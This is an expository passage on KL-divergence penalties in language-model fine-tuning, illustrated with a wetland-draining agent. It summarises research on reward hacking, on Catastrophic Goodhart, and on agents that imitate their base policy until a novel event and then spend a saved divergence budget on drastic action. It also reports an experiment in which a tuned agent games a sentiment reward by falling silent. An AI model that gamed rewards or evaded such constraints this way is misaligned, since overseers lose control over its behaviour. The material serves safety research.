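Developers of language models usually limit departures in another way. They start with a pretrained model, which predicts text, and train a separate reward model to predict which of two texts people prefer. They then tune the language model by reinforcement learning to produce texts that score highly, with a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model. The penalty uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For a new policy π and a base policy π₀,

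$$D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_x \pi(x) \ln \frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}$$

where x can be a text or an action. This is the same formula that measured how badly a candidate utility function forecast the votes, now applied to policies. The unit is the nat. The divergence is infinite if π ever does something that π₀ never does.

An agent that always drains the wetland has a divergence of ln(1/0.001), or 6.9 nats, from the managers' policy. That is small for such a complete change in behaviour, because the divergence grows only logarithmically as the managers' probability of draining falls. If they drained one marsh in a million, the agent's divergence would still be only 13.8 nats.

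A limit on divergence is also looser than a quantilizer's limit. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 never diverges from its base policy by more than ln 10, or 2.3 nats. But an agent constrained only by a divergence limit of 2.3 nats could drain the marsh with a probability of about 43 percent, instead of 1 percent.

Some other measures of distance are worse because they allow actions that the base policy never takes. Total variation distance, for instance, measures how much probability has moved from some actions to others. If the designers let the agent move a tenth of the probability, it could drain the marsh 10 percent of the time even if the managers never would. Any finite limit on KL divergence rules out such actions.

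### The penalty as Bayesian updating

With reward r(x) and penalty weight β, the tuned model should maximise

$$J(\pi) = E_\pi[r(x)] - \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

Writing out the divergence and putting the reward inside the logarithm gives

$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_x \pi(x) \ln \frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)\, e^{r(x)/\beta}}$$

Let Z be the sum of π₀(x)e^(r(x)/β) over all x, and define

$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_0(x)\, e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

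Substituting this into the previous line gives J(π) = β ln Z − β D_KL(π ‖ π*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero when π = π*, so π* is the best policy.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that this has the form of Bayes' rule. The pretrained model π₀ is the prior, e^(r(x)/β) acts as the likelihood, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. If r(x) is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive and β is 1, then π* is what the pretrained model would write, given that the text is inoffensive. Without the penalty, the best policy would produce only the highest-scoring text, even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) applies the same result to agents' action sequences.

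Korbak and colleagues argue that this view separates choosing the target distribution from training a model to match it. A designer could choose a different target, such as one that gives zero probability to forbidden words and otherwise keeps the pretrained model's relative probabilities. They acknowledge that the theory gives little guidance on choosing settings such as β, and that a reward model is only a proxy for what people want.

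For the wetland agent, the reward for draining is its average utility, 20p − 10, and the prior odds on draining are 1 to 999. The best policy drains with these probabilities:

| Penalty weight β | At p = 0.6 | At p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 percent | 0.7 percent |
| 2 | 0.27 percent | 12 percent |
| 1 | 0.73 percent | 95 percent |

Unlike a quantilizer, this agent can be driven to drain by a bad enough prior over utility functions. The formula treats the reward as evidence, but at p = 0.99 the reward mostly reflects what the designers assumed. The units matter again, because multiplying both utility functions by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten.

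Large errors in the reward can defeat the penalty more severely. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that when rewards have heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are much more common than under a normal distribution, a policy can have an arbitrarily high expected reward and an arbitrarily small divergence from the base policy while being no more useful. Suppose the base policy gets a reward above t with probability 1/t². A policy that raises the chance of a reward above a million from one in a trillion to one in 10,000 gains at least 100 in expected reward, but its divergence is only about 0.002 nats.

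If true usefulness has no upper limit and the errors are light-tailed and independent of it, lowering the penalty can make the best policy arbitrarily useful. Kwa and colleagues found that two open reward models had roughly light-tailed scores, though they doubt that real errors are independent. A reward with an upper limit also prevents the extreme case. The wetland's utilities are bounded, but the table shows that a reward of 9.8 is large enough to cause harm.

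### When the base policy is only a prediction

So far the base policy has been the managers' own behaviour. In practice, designers have only a model that predicts it. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) show in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that keeping an agent close to such a model may not keep it close to the people the model predicts.

Suppose the managers would never drain this marsh, but the model gives draining a probability of 0.001 because it hasn't seen enough cases to rule it out. This is an excellent forecast, with a divergence of only 0.001 nats from the managers to the model. An agent that always drains is 6.9 nats from the model but infinitely far from the managers. Training pushes a predictor to give high probability to what people do, but pushes it much less to rule out what they would never do. A careful Bayesian predictor also shouldn't rule out much in an unfamiliar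 situation.

The main theorem concerns an ideal predictor with a simplicity prior over all programs. It has watched trusted people act and now serves as the base policy. Let E be any event that has never happened before, and let U be the utility function the agent maximises. Once E happens, for any value v below the best achievable one, some policy achieves more than v with a divergence from the predictor, in bits, of less than

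$$d + K(U) + K(E) + K(v\,\xi)$$

K is the length of the shortest description, ξ is the probability the predictor assigned to the history so far, and d is a small constant. The bound covers the rest of the agent's life, however long that is.

The proof takes every program that predicts the trusted people and adds a clause: if E has happened, do whatever achieves more than v. The clause adds at most as many bits as the bound allows. If that is 30 bits, each altered program starts with at least 2⁻³⁰ times the weight of the original. Both make the same predictions until E happens, so no amount of earlier data changes this ratio. When E does happen, the predictor still gives the altered programs their share of its belief, and the agent can follow them for at most 30 bits, or 21 nats. (Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent used a similar pair of hypotheses to prevent harm.)

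E can be harmless and unrelated to marshes, such as the first time the river gauge reads exactly five metres. An agent with a lifetime budget of nats could imitate the managers until then and save the budget for draining the marsh. More training data helps only by using up the simple events, so that the next new one takes longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur eventually grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

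### A teacher who says nothing

Real language models are not ideal Bayesian predictors, so Cohen and colleagues tested whether tuning could exploit one in a similar way. They used the untuned version of Mixtral-8x7B, an open model that was nearly state of the art at the time. It wrote the student's side of a conversation and was also the base policy for an agent playing the teacher. A second model scored how positive each student reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received these scores as rewards. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens (words or parts of words).

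The researchers first tried the usual fixed penalty. Either the agent found a rewarding strategy and ignored the penalty, or the penalty was so strong that the agent never learned anything. They therefore built a network whose total divergence over a conversation could not exceed a set limit, either 10 or 20 nats. They trained three agents with the 20-nat limit and four with the 10-nat limit, and discarded one of the four because it had learned too little.

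With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5, and silence leaves room for many replies. The first few empty messages used much of the budget. After that, staying silent used little of it, because the base model assigned high probability to the pattern continuing. The agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more replies. With 10 nats, it pursued the same strategy with moderate success.

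GPT-3.5 Turbo then compared pairs of conversations and chose the base model's teacher over the 20-nat teacher 88.7 percent of the time, and over the 10-nat teacher 84.7 percent of the time. Doubling the conversation length under the same total budget did not make empty messages less frequent, and with 20 nats they became more frequent. Developers who watch the average divergence per token could therefore miss a permanent change in behaviour.

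With a budget of 10 nats, an agent can always do something that the base model does in about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would repeatedly say nothing to a student. If they are right, the agent behaved less like real people than its budget seemed to allow.

The experiment supports only part of the theory. It shows that an agent can redirect a predictor into a simple pattern with only a small penalty, but the theorem's policies are simple because they earn a high reward, while silence is simple for another reason. The agent was also far too weak to wait for an unusual event and then change its behaviour. Still, the wetland agent wouldn't need such a plan, because "drain" is already a simple pattern.

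### "Don't do anything I mightn't do"

The alternative that Cohen and colleagues propose is to measure distance from a pessimistic predictor. This predictor keeps a set of plausible models of the trusted people and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it:

$$\nu_\alpha(a \mid h) = \min_{\nu \in M_\alpha} \nu(a \mid h)$$

The predictor selects M_α, the set of plausible models after history h, by the same rule as Bengio and colleagues' guardrail. If the correct model μ is in the set, ν_α never gives an action a higher probability than that of the people taking it. Any policy within b nats of ν_α is therefore within b nats of the people's own policy. If they would never drain the marsh, ν_α gives draining zero probability, so no finite b permits a policy that has any chance of draining it.

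Suppose three plausible models give draining probabilities of 0, 0.001 and 0.01. The pessimistic predictor gives 0 to draining and 0.99 to keeping the land. The missing 0.01 measures how much the models disagree, and an imitator that followed this predictor would have a 0.01 chance of asking a person for help. The cubes of these probabilities have a finite sum over all time, so the probability of asking tends to zero. An agent that maximises utility close to ν_α should also be able to ask instead of acting.

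The pessimistic penalty, summarized by the slogan "Don't do anything I mightn't do", discourages the agent from doing anything people might never do, whereas the ordinary penalty discourages only what the agent knows they would never do.

Nobody yet knows how to compute the pessimistic predictor efficiently, so Cohen and colleagues could not test it. A group of separately trained models might approximate the set, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this when a catastrophe is possible, because every model in the group might miss the same possibility. As with the guardrail, the guarantee depends on a prior, here over models of people, because designers have to match α to the prior probability of μ. The agent also gives up good actions that people might never have taken, such as draining a marsh that the district would be better off without.

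### What closeness costs in practice

The developers of some recent language models, including GLM-4.5 and Olmo, have dropped the divergence penalty for tasks where fixed rules can check the answer, according to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026). Cohen and colleagues' statement that all leading language models were tuned with such a penalty is therefore no longer quite right. According to the 2026 paper, the penalty slows training and may not improve performance. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) had already noted that an explicit penalty often changes little compared with stopping training early.

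A strong penalty can also prevent useful learning. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) describes a language model that learned to exploit the program grading its work, doing so 49.8 percent of the time under one prompt. A heavier divergence penalty suppressed this, but the model's accuracy stayed within 3 percentage points of its starting level. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) reports a similar result for agents held close to a known safe policy. When the best policy was very different from the safe one, often no single penalty strength both stopped the cheating and allowed the improvement. The wetland poses the same problem because draining it departs equally far from the managers' policy whether u1 or u2 is right.

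Developers can also leave the model unchanged, draw N answers from it and use the one with the highest score. This best-of-N method has a limit like a quantilizer's, because it picks any given answer at most N times as often as the base model produces it. With N = 75, the agent would drain the wetland at most 7.2 percent of the time. But a larger N also favours answers that are scored too high by mistake, and *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that the true reward can rise at first and then fall as N grows.

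Choosing among several high-scoring actions can work better than always taking the top one. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a robot did this with 75 candidate actions. At the better settings, the share of tasks it completed safely rose by 8 to 9 percentage points from 43.8 percent, but choosing too widely lost most of the gain. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) instead lowers the scores of answers that look unlike the base model's typical ones, because the reward model is less reliable on them.

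Ackermann and colleagues replace the divergence penalty. They argue that false rewards often form sharp peaks, where a small change in the answer makes the score collapse, so they train the model to prefer flatter regions. This did better than a divergence penalty across their experiments with language models. They don't show that it avoids regions that are flat but wrong. The wetland agent makes that kind of error at p = 0.99, because it assigns high value to every way of draining the marsh, which leaves no sharp peak to avoid.
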